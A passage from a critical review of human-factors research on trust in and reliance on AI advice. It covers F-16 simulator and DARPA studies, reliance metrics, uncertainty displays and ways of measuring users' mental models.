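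The results for behaviour are harder to interpret. Questionnaire scores correlated with compliance (0.48) and with performance (0.41), meaning how often people correctly told targets from decoys. The rating did not correlate significantly with either, although the paper's discussion describes both trust measures as related to performance. One possible reason for the difference is that people already knew how well they had done when they filled in the questionnaire, and success may have raised their scores.

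The lack of a link between ratings and compliance is also statistically odd. Both were much higher in the good missions, and by the arithmetic above, that alone should have produced a correlation of around 0.5. Scielzo and Lin don't explain why it didn't.

Compliance, like any rate of agreement, doesn't show whether the advice people rejected was bad. Formulas for appropriate reliance, covered in the next section, deal with this by counting good and bad advice separately.

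### First impressions

Scielzo and Lin conclude that the accuracy of the advice early in a mission anchored trust for the rest of it. Trust ratings in mission 3, where the advice started well and then went bad, did not differ significantly from those in mission 2, where it was always good. Ratings in mission 1, where the advice started badly and then improved, did not differ significantly from those in mission 4, where it was always bad.

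A simpler explanation for part of this is that people may have rated mission 3 higher because its advice was better overall. If three of its five recommendations were good, its advice was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in mission 1. If only two were good, as the published plan suggests, both missions were at 40 percent and only the order could explain the difference in ratings. The discrepancy in the paper therefore affects one of its main findings. The researchers also compared averages for whole missions and did not publish ratings from before and after the advice changed, which would show directly whether trust stayed the same.

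An earlier experiment had a better design for this question. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the 1 to 5 rating with 28 people who used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors. Route advice alternated between good and poor every three minutes, so every mission had equal time for each and only the order differed. Average ratings didn't differ between missions that started with good advice and those that started with poor advice. But people rejected more of the good recommendations after a poor start, an average of 2.68 compared with 2.05. First impressions seem to have affected what people did more than the trust they reported.

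Hartzler and colleagues also found that ratings were modestly related to behaviour. Participants were more likely to accept a recommendation without reading it when their last rating was high. This finding rests on few cases, because participants read 81 percent of the recommendations and accepted only 23 unread. As in the later F-16 study, ratings had no meaningful correlation with performance.

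Continuous self-report was also intrusive. Participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher told them to respond, and Hartzler and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have added to their workload. A pilot under fire would presumably ignore more prompts. This is one reason researchers want sensors that can measure trust without interrupting the pilot.

### The heart-rate result

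The F-16 study planned to collect several body signals, but the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the wireless data and the experimenters made mistakes as well. Only heart rate from the pilots was usable. (The paper often calls it heart-rate variability, which is the variation in time between beats, but the analysis concerns heart rate.)

Scielzo and Lin compared pilots' heart rates in the 30 seconds before and after each feedback message with their heart rates during the rest of the mission. On a logarithmic scale, heart rates averaged 0.03 below each pilot's baseline around the messages and 0.01 below it at other times. The difference is about 7 percent of the standard deviation, which was about 0.28. A randomly chosen reading from near a message would be lower than one from the rest of the mission about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

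The difference was statistically significant, but the test assumed that every reading was independent. A pilot's heart rate barely changes from one second to the next, so a thousand readings from one person contain far less information than one reading from each of a thousand people. With about 2,500 independent readings in each group, a difference this small would be significant at the 1 percent level. A sensor can quickly collect that many readings from a few pilots, but the study had at most 14 pilots. A sounder analysis would calculate one difference for each pilot and test those, or use a statistical model that accounts for repeated readings from the same person.

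Even a reliable difference would be weak evidence about trust, because the comparison wasn't between moments of high and low trust. It mixed messages that confirmed the advice with messages that contradicted it, so it shows at most that pilots' heart activity differs slightly around feedback.

The same problem affects the correlation between rating and questionnaire, but less severely. The correlation comes from 82 missions flown by no more than 28 people. If the missions were independent, the true correlation would probably lie between 0.43 and 0.72. If each person's extra missions added no new information, the range would widen to 0.28 to 0.79. Both ranges are above zero, but the correlation could be fairly weak.

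The study is also too small to support many conclusions about pilots in particular. They were more inclined than the novices to trust technology in general (3.96 compared with 3.58 out of 5). But their average age was 50, compared with 33 for the novices, so age could explain the difference just as well as flying experience. This doesn't affect the comparison between good and bad advice, because everyone flew all four missions.

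Both authors work for CAE USA, which paid for the study and whose parent company sells flight simulators. CAE staff also helped develop the rating that the study recommends to other researchers. These ties are not evidence of bias, but the rating needs testing by people with no commercial interest in it, especially as the paper's discussion is more favourable than its results.

### Measuring trust in real dogfights

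DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studied the same question in air combat through its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019. An AI handles close combat between aircraft while the pilot on board manages the wider battle. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the aims include measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting pilots' trust.

*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a set of slides by a former manager of the programme, outlines one method. The pilot divides attention between a mission commander's task and a partly automated dogfight, while an eye tracker in the helmet records where the pilot looks. A pilot who trusts the AI should leave it alone and get on with the other task. Javorsek says the result measures how workload is distributed, which is a more modest claim than measuring trust.

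Test pilots tried this kind of set-up in L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the cockpit sensors gave researchers "clues" about whether a pilot trusted the AI. *Automating Flight Control* (Leonida, 2021), a trade article, says a safety pilot carried out the AI's commands. A test pilot who knew this might have been calm because a colleague had the controls.

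Highland, Schnell and colleagues tested nine pilots in live flight for *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022). They inferred trust from whether pilots switched the AI off, how much they checked on it and how hard they were working mentally, and validated these indicators against conventional self-reports. They had not yet worked out how to tell whether a pilot's trust was too high, too low or about right.

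How often people switch the AI off, a familiar measure from self-driving cars, can't show differences in trust if nobody switches it off. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that safety pilots never had to disengage the AI when it flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights over California. The pilots may have trusted it fully, or been nervous throughout but seen no reason to act.

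Gaze varies much more, but researchers have to decide what it means. Leonida reports that DARPA hoped to treat frequent looks out of the window as a sign that the pilot was checking on the AI. In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) expected long looks at important parts of a drone operator's screen to show trust. So researchers may interpret attention to the machine's work as distrust in one task and as trust in another.

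Gibbs and colleagues used eye-tracking data from 22 people in the tornado experiment. They trained models to predict, from the previous 30 seconds of gaze, whether a person's next trust rating would be high or low for that person. The best models were right 76 percent of the time. They identified every case of low trust, and 76 percent of the cases they labelled as low trust were labelled correctly. These three figures are possible together only if the models labelled practically every case as low trust. Since 76 percent of the cases were low, a program that always predicted low trust, without using the gaze data, would have done as well. Another model, meant to work on people it had not been trained on, performed poorly.

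### Why effort and stress look like distrust

A pilot's heart speeds up, palms sweat and pupils widen in much the same way whether the cause is worry about the AI, a difficult calculation or an enemy aircraft, so a sensor that records these reactions does not show what caused them.

| Signal | Interpretation as distrust | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast heartbeat or sweating | The pilot is worried about the AI | Physical strain in a tight turn, heat, fear of the enemy |
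| Wide pupils | The pilot is working hard to check the AI | Dim light, a difficult battle-management task |
| Frequent looks outside | The pilot is checking the AI's flying | The enemy is close, or the other task is easy |
| Taking back control | The pilot doesn't trust the AI | The AI is making a mistake, or a safety rule requires it |

A body signal may be strongly linked to distrust and still be a poor way to detect it. Suppose a pilot distrusts the AI for 20 minutes of a 100-minute flight, and the pilot's heart races for 18 of them. The pilot trusts the AI for the other 80 minutes, but combat makes the pilot's heart race for 40 of them. An alarm triggered by a racing heart would sound for 58 minutes, and the pilot would trust the AI for more than two-thirds of that time.

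CAE has also used the same signals to judge engagement, workload, awareness, stress or fatigue. Biometric Update's *New academic research applies biometric measurements to flight training* describes CAE's project with Southern Methodist University, which measured gaze, pupil size and heart rate. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022), a University of Iowa thesis, investigated how much factors such as the distance between aircraft affect a pilot's workload in aerial combat while an AI is flying. If the effect is large, an apparent loss of trust may only reflect the higher workload when an enemy comes closer.

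A more recent Iowa experiment shows how hard it is to separate trust from mental workload. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots do combat tasks in real aircraft while an AI appeared to be flying. They tested a system designed to help pilots divide their attention between the AI and their other work. With the system, performance and trust rose and workload fell. Because trust and workload changed together, a sensor that detected only workload would have seemed to measure trust just as well.

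To separate trust from workload, researchers need to change one while holding the other steady. The F-16 study made this possible by varying the quality of the advice and the hostile boats independently. If heart rate had changed with the advice but not with the boats, it would have been a better candidate for a measure of trust. Scielzo and Lin did not publish that comparison, and they suspect that avoiding the boats was too easy to add much workload anyway.

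Workload affects compliance too, but not always in the same direction. In mission 1 of the F-16 study, people who reported a heavier workload followed less of the advice. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who did four computer tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. These aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was high. Their scores on Jian and colleagues' twelve-statement questionnaire didn't predict how much they used it, in an analysis that did account for repeated measurements of the same person. Ranes and colleagues left body signals out of their trust measures because, they argued, these reflect stress more directly than trust.

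Calibrating trust means matching a pilot's trust to how far the AI deserves it at that moment, and even a perfect trust sensor would measure only the pilot's trust. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes a display that showed pilots the AI's estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, so that they could trust the AI less when the odds were poor. The estimate proved difficult to compute, and Taylor warns that it has to be reliable to be useful.

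## Experiments on following AI advice

The F-16 study recorded whether people followed the drones' advice, but not what they would have decided without it. Most laboratory experiments on AI advice avoid this problem by recording two answers for each case, one before the participant sees the AI's answer and a final one afterward. Psychologists devised this method to study advice between people and call it the judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

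### Simple measures and what they miss

The agreement rate is the share of all cases where the person's final answer matches the AI's. It includes cases where the person would have given that answer anyway, so a doctor who ignores the AI will still agree with it on obvious fractures.

The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer, counting only cases where their first answer differed from the AI's. This excludes agreement by coincidence, but a switch to a wrong answer counts the same as a switch to a right one.

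For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Suppose an officer guesses that a convoy needs 40 minutes, the AI says 60, and the officer settles on 50. The weight is the 10-minute change divided by the 20-minute gap between the first guess and the advice, or 0.5. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down.) Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it would give 1. The weight doesn't show whether the advice was good, and it is undefined when the first guess equals the advice. It also doesn't show direction, so an officer who moved from 40 to 30, away from the advice, would score 0.5 too. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the group adopted the advice and the other half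 ignored it.

The most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, is the accuracy of people's final answers. Accuracy shows how well people did but not how they used the advice, because someone who accepts all of a good AI's advice will score well without judging any of it.

### Separating good reliance from bad

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed separate rates for good and bad advice, each running from 0 to 1. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Neither rate includes cases in which the AI only confirms the first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

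Suppose two participants each judge 100 yes-or-no cases. For each participant, the first answer and the AI's answer are both right in 45 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in 30, and only the participant is right in 15. Neither participant changes an answer when the AI agrees with it. Participant A switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 30 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps the original answer in 6 of the 15 where only the participant is right. Participant B switches in 12 of the 30 and keeps the original answer in 12 of the 15.

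| Measure | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to good advice | 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8 | 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4 |
| Holding firm against bad advice | 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 | 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8 |
| Disagreements in which the AI prevails | 24 + 9 = 33 of 45 | 12 + 3 = 15 of 45 |
| Final accuracy | 45 + 24 + 6 = 75 | 45 + 12 + 12 = 69 |

The two sets of rates mirror each other, but A is more accurate because the AI is right in twice as many of the disagreements as the person is. If the AI were right in 15 of them and the person in 30, A would score 69 and B would score 75.

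The rates also show that A and B are about equally good at telling good advice from bad. A accepts 80 percent of the good advice and 60 percent of the bad, while B accepts 40 percent and 20 percent. The gap is 20 points for both, so they differ mostly in how readily they follow the AI. Someone who decided whether to switch by tossing a coin would have no gap, and their two rates would add up to about 1.

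In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. On average, people who saw only the AI's verdicts switched to good advice 30 percent of the time and kept their own correct answer against bad advice 72 percent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people still switched to bad advice 28 percent of the time, almost as often as they switched to good advice, so they seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was good or bad. Each person's rates were also based on very few reviews. People were right about 55 percent of the time on their own, so if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, each rate came from about four reviews, and one decision could change it by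 25 percentage points.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the final answers are more accurate than those of either the person or the AI alone. In the example, the person alone scores 60 and the AI alone scores 75, so neither participant meets this standard. Participant A only matches the AI's score, which A could have done by accepting every answer. Sometimes nobody can meet the standard. If an AI makes random mistakes that a person has no way to detect, the best policy with a superior AI is to accept everything, and a rate of 0 for holding firm would be sensible.

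Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. The older definition is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person ends up giving, including those the person had already chosen. For A, that is 19 of 25, or 76 percent. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases where the person was right at first, which gives 9 of 15, or 60 percent. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the same 9 cases by all 45 disagreements, which gives 20 percent. Over-reliance percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when people behaved identically.

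### Warning people about a model's limits

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) investigated whether telling people about an AI's weaknesses brings their trust closer to what the AI deserves. They recruited 418 people in the UK, of varied ages, sexes and regions, to evaluate an AI that looks for melanoma in images of skin lesions.

Each participant saw 15 cases, each with an image, a score for how likely melanoma was, a score for how reliable the model's prediction was for that image, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and to estimate its accuracy. They also filled in a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best could earn a bonus, so reporting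 high or low trust did not affect anyone's chance of earning it.

Beforehand, the researchers had randomly assigned people to one of five introductions. The fullest included a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal. Ratings of trust and trustworthiness were nearly identical, so the researchers combined them.

| Introduction | Average trust during the task |
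|---|---|
| No examples | 66.8 |
| Two confident predictions | 69.8 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| One of each | 71.2 |
| One of each, plus the warning | 73.1 |

People who received the warning trusted the AI more than people who saw no examples. This was the only significant difference between the warned group and any other. The questionnaire showed a similar gap, but the gap was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as how readily people trust AI in general.

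Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing limits can affect case-by-case trust and its calibration. Their evidence for this is weak, because the warned group had also seen two examples and the comparison group had seen none. The fair comparison is with people who saw the same kind of examples without the warning. Those people averaged 71.2 and the warned group averaged 73.1, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the warning had any effect, though it may have reassured people by making the developers seem honest.

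The researchers also measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set a person saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, while the introductions added only about 3 percent. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how well the AI was doing. But most of their benchmarks came from the same sets of cases, so the distance would vary between sets even if nobody noticed. If everyone rated their trust at 70, they would be 20 points off on a set where the AI was right 90 percent of the time and 10 points off on a set where it was right 60 percent of the time. The set of cases explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

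Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. This is unsurprising, because participants never learned which predictions were correct and few could have diagnosed a melanoma themselves.

The three slider ratings correlated with one another at between 0.87 and 0.93. When people rate their trust in a single prediction, they may just be estimating the chance that it is right. The study also did not measure reliance, because participants never had to make a decision, such as whether to see a doctor.

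### Showing how uncertain a language model is

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured both trust and behaviour. They gave 192 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer that a language model had written in advance. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could click on links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

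A quarter of the participants saw only the model's answer. The rest also saw how uncertain the model was, in one of three forms: a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its reasoning, or shading on each word. More detail might make people more careful, because it shows them where a mistake is likely.

| Display | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
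| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Word-by-word shading raised agreement significantly, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with people who saw no uncertainty, those who saw the shading agreed more often with both right answers (89 percent against 83) and wrong ones (57 percent against 52). With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these increases nearly cancel out in their effect on accuracy. A table in the same paper gives slightly different figures, with a smaller rise for wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three displays with the baseline on about a dozen measures, so one or two significant differences could be due to chance, and this result needs repeating.

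People shown scores for each step agreed with the AI about as often as the baseline group did, but they checked it less. They clicked on links in 32 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent in the baseline group, and searched the web in 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. If reliance includes not checking a system, these people relied on the AI more, although their agreement rate does not show it.

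Villavicencio and colleagues see this drop in checking as a risk, but most of the web searches people skipped may have been unnecessary. People who saw scores for each step searched in 16 percent of cases when the AI was right and 34 percent when it was wrong. The baseline group's overall average was also 34 percent. However, the people who saw scores did not end up more accurate.

Neither self-reported trust at the end of the study nor confidence in the AI's answers differed significantly between the four groups. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have missed the displays' effects on agreement and checking.

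Participants in the study did not answer before they saw the AI's answer, as they would have in a two-step experiment, so nobody can calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two rates. But two-step experiments may underestimate how much bad advice people accept from chatbots. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people followed less bad advice when they had to commit to an answer first, and most people who consult a chatbot see its answer before they have settled on their own.

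### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Estimates of the link between trust and reliance vary widely, from almost none in Porter and Fealing's experiment to a moderate correlation for the questionnaire in the F-16 study. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's trust in the system and how often they followed its advice. That link is useful for a group of people, but trust accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in their behaviour, so it would be a poor guide to what one person will do.

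Even that figure is doubtful. *Show me the evidence* also gives the correlation within each of its three groups of participants, which saw different kinds of explanation or none. All three correlations are negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), so within each group the people who trusted the AI more apparently followed it less. These results and the positive overall correlation can both be correct only if the groups' averages are so far apart that the groups account for roughly half of the variation in both trust and agreement. In the skin-lesion study, the five introductions accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. More likely, one of the two analyses has the wrong sign.

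It is also unclear what the trust scale measured. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports identical correlations but calls the attitude "subjective reliance" rather than trust, and describes the scale as measuring trust and "belief intention". If the scale mixes attitudes with intentions, as many do, it would probably predict behaviour better than a scale that asks only about trust.

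Timing also affects these correlations. Schemmer and colleagues asked people about trust after they had finished judging the reviews. People may then rate their trust in an AI by remembering how often they followed its advice, in which case following the advice produces the rating and not the other way round.

A strong correlation would still not show that trusting people use advice well. Schemmer and colleagues predicted that more trust would make people more likely to switch to good advice but less likely to hold firm against bad advice. Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person. In the earlier example, participant A could be the more trusting of the two and do better than the other participant on one set of cases but worse on another. Average trust can also stay about the same while behaviour improves. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations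 to the AI's verdicts, switching to good advice rose from 30 to 39 percent, while trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 out of 7.

### Whether to measure trust at all

If trust predicts behaviour so unevenly, researchers could measure only what people do. Benk and Sokol (2026) go further in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, arguing that the focus on trust gets in the way of better decisions. Bidirectional alignment means that people and AI systems adapt to each other.

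They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter on that path, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The AI's claim about the distance was true and the hiker was right to believe it, so by the usual measures this was a success. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or call someone with more experience.

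Benk and Sokol's argument has three steps. First, following an AI's advice is a form of delegation, which is only one way of coping with uncertainty. Others include using fixed rules and taking small, reversible steps. Calibrating trust helps people decide whether the AI is suited to the task, but not whether delegating is a good idea.

Second, calibration requires a correct answer to compare the AI with, a standard that stays the same, and a fixed set of goals and options. Some problems have all of these, and decision theorists call them small-world problems. In large-world problems, people may not know all their options or may still be working out what they want, and talking to the AI may change what they want. Researchers often turn a large-world problem into a small-world one so that they can score the answers.

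Third, an AI could help people with large-world problems by suggesting different strategies or helping them clarify their goals. An experiment in which people can only accept or reject a recommendation does not allow either kind of help.

The argument about the limits of the standard experiment is persuasive, but the hiker example is weaker than it seems. An AI that compares only distances may deserve complete trust about which path is shorter but none about which is safer in a storm. A hiker who treated its answer about distance as an answer about safety had badly calibrated trust. Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful for small-world problems and that trust still matters, so their title overstates their claim. They also admit that it is difficult to judge the process instead of the outcome, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

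Benk and Sokol's point about measurement is stronger. They say that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although only reliance is about behaviour. In a typical study, researchers make the AI better or worse and count how often people follow its advice. Some then call the result calibrated trust, and others call it appropriate reliance. If researchers measure trust by agreement with the AI, a finding that trust leads to agreement is true by definition. This criticism doesn't apply to every study, since Ventura and colleagues measured calibration entirely with ratings.

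*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a prototype chatbot for hiring, finance and legal work that estimates how much its user trusts it and responds if that seems too high or too low. The estimate combines how often the user adopts the chatbot's outputs, which gets about 85 percent of the weight, with the user's own ratings. Suppose a lawyer with a deadline adopts everything but rates the chatbot at only 0.2 out of 1. A simple weighted average would be 0.845 × 1 + 0.155 × 0.2 = 0.88. (The actual formula also allows for uncertainty.) If the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness was 0.6, the system would classify the lawyer's trust as too high and display a warning. But the lawyer already distrusts the chatbot, and needs more time or a better tool. This is the best reason to measure users' attitudes separately from their behavior, because a warning may help someone who trusts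 the chatbot too much but not someone who is short of time.

Trust can also change when the outcome stays the same. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI corrected the mistake. Every participant received a valid schedule. Those who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, but trust in the AI did not rise when it caught the mistake. The final schedules alone would not have revealed the loss of trust in the adviser. Asking people whether they would use the adviser again measures only a stated intention after one short session, but it gives evidence about a choice they could not make in the experiment.

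*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no correct answer to score advice against. Without one, researchers can't calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' rates or say whether people's trust in the advice is calibrated. They can still ask people whether they trust it and why.

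## DARPA's explainable AI programme: explanations and mental models

An AI that gives reasons for its advice might help people tell good advice from bad. DARPA pursued this idea from 2017 to 2021 in its Explainable AI programme. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the problem behind it: the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks, tended to be harder to understand than less accurate ones, such as decision trees.

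Eleven teams tried to make accurate models easier to explain. Some trained neural networks to use features that people would recognise, and some built models with a more readable structure. Others experimented with a finished model from the outside and built a simpler one to imitate it. The programme was meant for two kinds of user: intelligence analysts, who decide which of a system's findings to pursue, and operators, who decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and developed ways to test whether explanations helped.

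### From explanation to performance

The programme assumed that a good explanation gives users a better mental model of the system, so they know when to trust it and when not to. It expected this calibrated trust to lead to appropriate reliance, which would help the person and the system perform better together. Published versions of this sequence differ over whether trust comes before or after performance, but all of them depend on the mental model. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to every stakeholder, arguing that explanations give people what they want mainly by improving their understanding.

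Alarcon and Capiola (2025), two psychologists at the Air Force Research Laboratory, still use a similar chain. In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, they propose that mental models shape attitudes, including trust, and that attitudes shape behaviour. They also cite research showing that fewer than 1 percent of explainable AI studies include people using the systems, so most of the field has never tested the chain.

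Any step can fail, since an operator may misunderstand a clear explanation, or understand the system well but be too busy to act on it. Gunning and Aha therefore planned to compare four conditions: a system that explained every decision, the same system with partial explanations, the same system with none, and a standard system that could not explain its decisions. Comparing the same system with full explanations and with none shows whether the explanations help. Comparing the explainable system with the standard one shows whether that help outweighs any performance lost by making the model explainable.

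### Measures for each link

The psychology team published its measures in *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023).

| What researchers measure | How they measure it | Who supplies the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | Seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has enough detail | Researchers who did not build the system |
| Satisfaction | Seven very similar statements, rated from 1 to 5 | Users who have worked with the system |
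| Mental model | Interviews, diagrams, predictions and other tasks | Users, whom researchers compare with an expert or with the system's real outputs |
| Trust | Eight statements, rated from 1 to 5 | Users |
| Joint performance | Successes, speed, or the number of cases needed to reach a set standard | The user and the system together |

Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel they understand the system well enough. The team warns that people can feel satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong, and often overestimate how well they understand complicated things. Asking people to explain something in their own words can correct that overestimate.

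A high total on the trust statements shows strong approval but not calibrated trust. One statement includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and agreeing fully with that would be overtrust in almost any real system. Another concerns speed, which a person could rate highly in a system they distrust. The team accepts that its scale, like the older ones, treats trust as a fixed state when it is a process.

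### How to elicit and score a mental model

Researchers can ask people to think aloud while they work, to draw a diagram of the system, or to find mistakes planted in an explanation. In another method, ShadowBox Lite, people read an explanation of something such as a car's cruise control, list what is right and wrong with the explanation, and compare their list with an expert's. These tasks produce mostly words and drawings. To score them, researchers break each person's account into simple statements and calculate what percentage of an expert's statements it contains.

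Suppose the operator of the unmanned vehicle described at the start gets the same explanation after every trip: the software took the shortest road on which no sensor had reported the pursuer. This explanation is clear and true, but it leaves out that the software treats a dead sensor as one that has detected nothing. The operator assumes that the vehicle avoids roads with dead sensors, as a sensible driver would.

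An expert might describe the system in four statements: sensors report the pursuer, the software rules out roads with reports, it picks the shortest remaining road, and it counts dead sensors as clear. An operator who gives the first three scores 75 percent. If the operator also says, wrongly, that the software avoids dead sensors, the score stays the same. The percentage measures how complete a mental model is, so researchers have to count errors separately.

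A prediction task exposes the mistake more directly. The operator sees 20 maps with sensor reports and predicts whether the vehicle will take the shortest road or a detour. The results might look like this:

| Cases | Vehicle takes the shortest road | Operator predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with every sensor working | 7 | 11 |
| 8 with a dead sensor and no reports on the shortest road | 8 | 2 |
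| All 20 | 15 | 13 |

The operator is right 65 percent of the time, but always answering "shortest road" would have been right 75 percent of the time. The breakdown is more informative than the total, because the operator does very well when the sensors work and very badly when one is dead. Those wrong predictions are also the dangerous ones, because the operator expects the vehicle to avoid a road that nobody is watching and so has no reason to step in.

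This operator could still rate the explanation 5 out of 5 for satisfaction, because users rate whether an explanation seems complete and this one has no obvious gap. If the sensors had worked on every trip so far, the operator's experience would also have supported the mistaken mental model.

The score also depends on which cases the researchers choose. With 18 ordinary cases and only two with dead sensors, the same operator would probably get about 17 right. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends choosing cases for a clear reason, testing unusual ones as well as typical ones, and asking people how confident they are and why. It also mentions later studies suggesting that people need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model. That may be true of a system's ordinary behaviour, but an operator who saw ten trips with working sensors would learn nothing about what the system does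 when a sensor is dead.

People can predict a system well without a real mental model of it. If a system is right 90 percent of the time, someone who knows the correct answers and assumes the system is always right will predict 90 percent of its outputs. They will miss the 10 percent that are mistakes, which are the outputs they most need to predict.

Different measures of the same mental model may also give different results. The team cites a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour. In another study, people ran a simulated factory process well although their understanding of it was limited and sometimes wrong. Good performance therefore does not prove that someone has a good mental model, although some researchers have treated it as if it did. The team recommends using more than one task, which is practical because 10 to 12 participants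 are enough for this part of a study.

### What people in different roles wanted

Members of the same group also asked professionals what they wanted to know about AI systems. For *Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), they interviewed 18 people with experience of AI or autonomous systems, many of them in defence or intelligence work. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average. The researchers combined the answers into a "playbook" for developers.

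| Role | What the playbook lists |
|---|---|
| Lawyer | Biases, assumptions and limits, and enough understanding to explain the system to clients |
| Procurement officer | How the system works, what data trained it, and whether those data fit the conditions of use |
| Developer | Realistic examples of use, and the point at which more data stops being worth the cost |
| Trainer | Many edge cases (situations near the limits of what the system can handle) and signs that one is approaching |
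| System evaluator | How outputs depend on inputs, and access to developers when the system does something bizarre |
| Policymaker | Weaknesses and biases, with demonstrations that include edge cases |
| End user | How the system works and why it made a decision, with a chance to experiment with it |

The researchers had expected everyone to want better explanations than they were getting, but only about half did. Four people said that they or others did not need the technical details, eleven said that they or others sometimes did, and at least two said both. Five complained that explanations were always too shallow or too detailed. One said that users give up on a system if they can't work it out within ten minutes without training, but another liked to sit beside the developers and ask them basic questions.

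People agreed more about where to look for answers. They asked about the data more often than about the AI's inner workings, because a system trained on the wrong data can't be trusted however well its algorithm works. Many wanted to talk to an engineer they trusted, or to change the inputs and see what happened. One interviewee disliked using tools they could not explain, because they would have to tell a commander, "I do not really know how this answer came out". In that case the commander's understanding depends on the operator's, so an explanation needs to satisfy both of them.

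Hoffman and colleagues explain the conflicting wishes by noting that people differ in their skills and immediate goals, and that most hold several roles. Someone who can phone a trusted developer may not need a written explanation. Their account is plausible, but it could fit almost any pattern of answers.

The interviews also complicate Razin and Alexander's claim that different stakeholders need different evidence. People in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing. Users and policy analysts, for example, may both need to understand edge cases. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that needs differ only somewhat between stakeholder groups, and that a person's current role matters more than their group.

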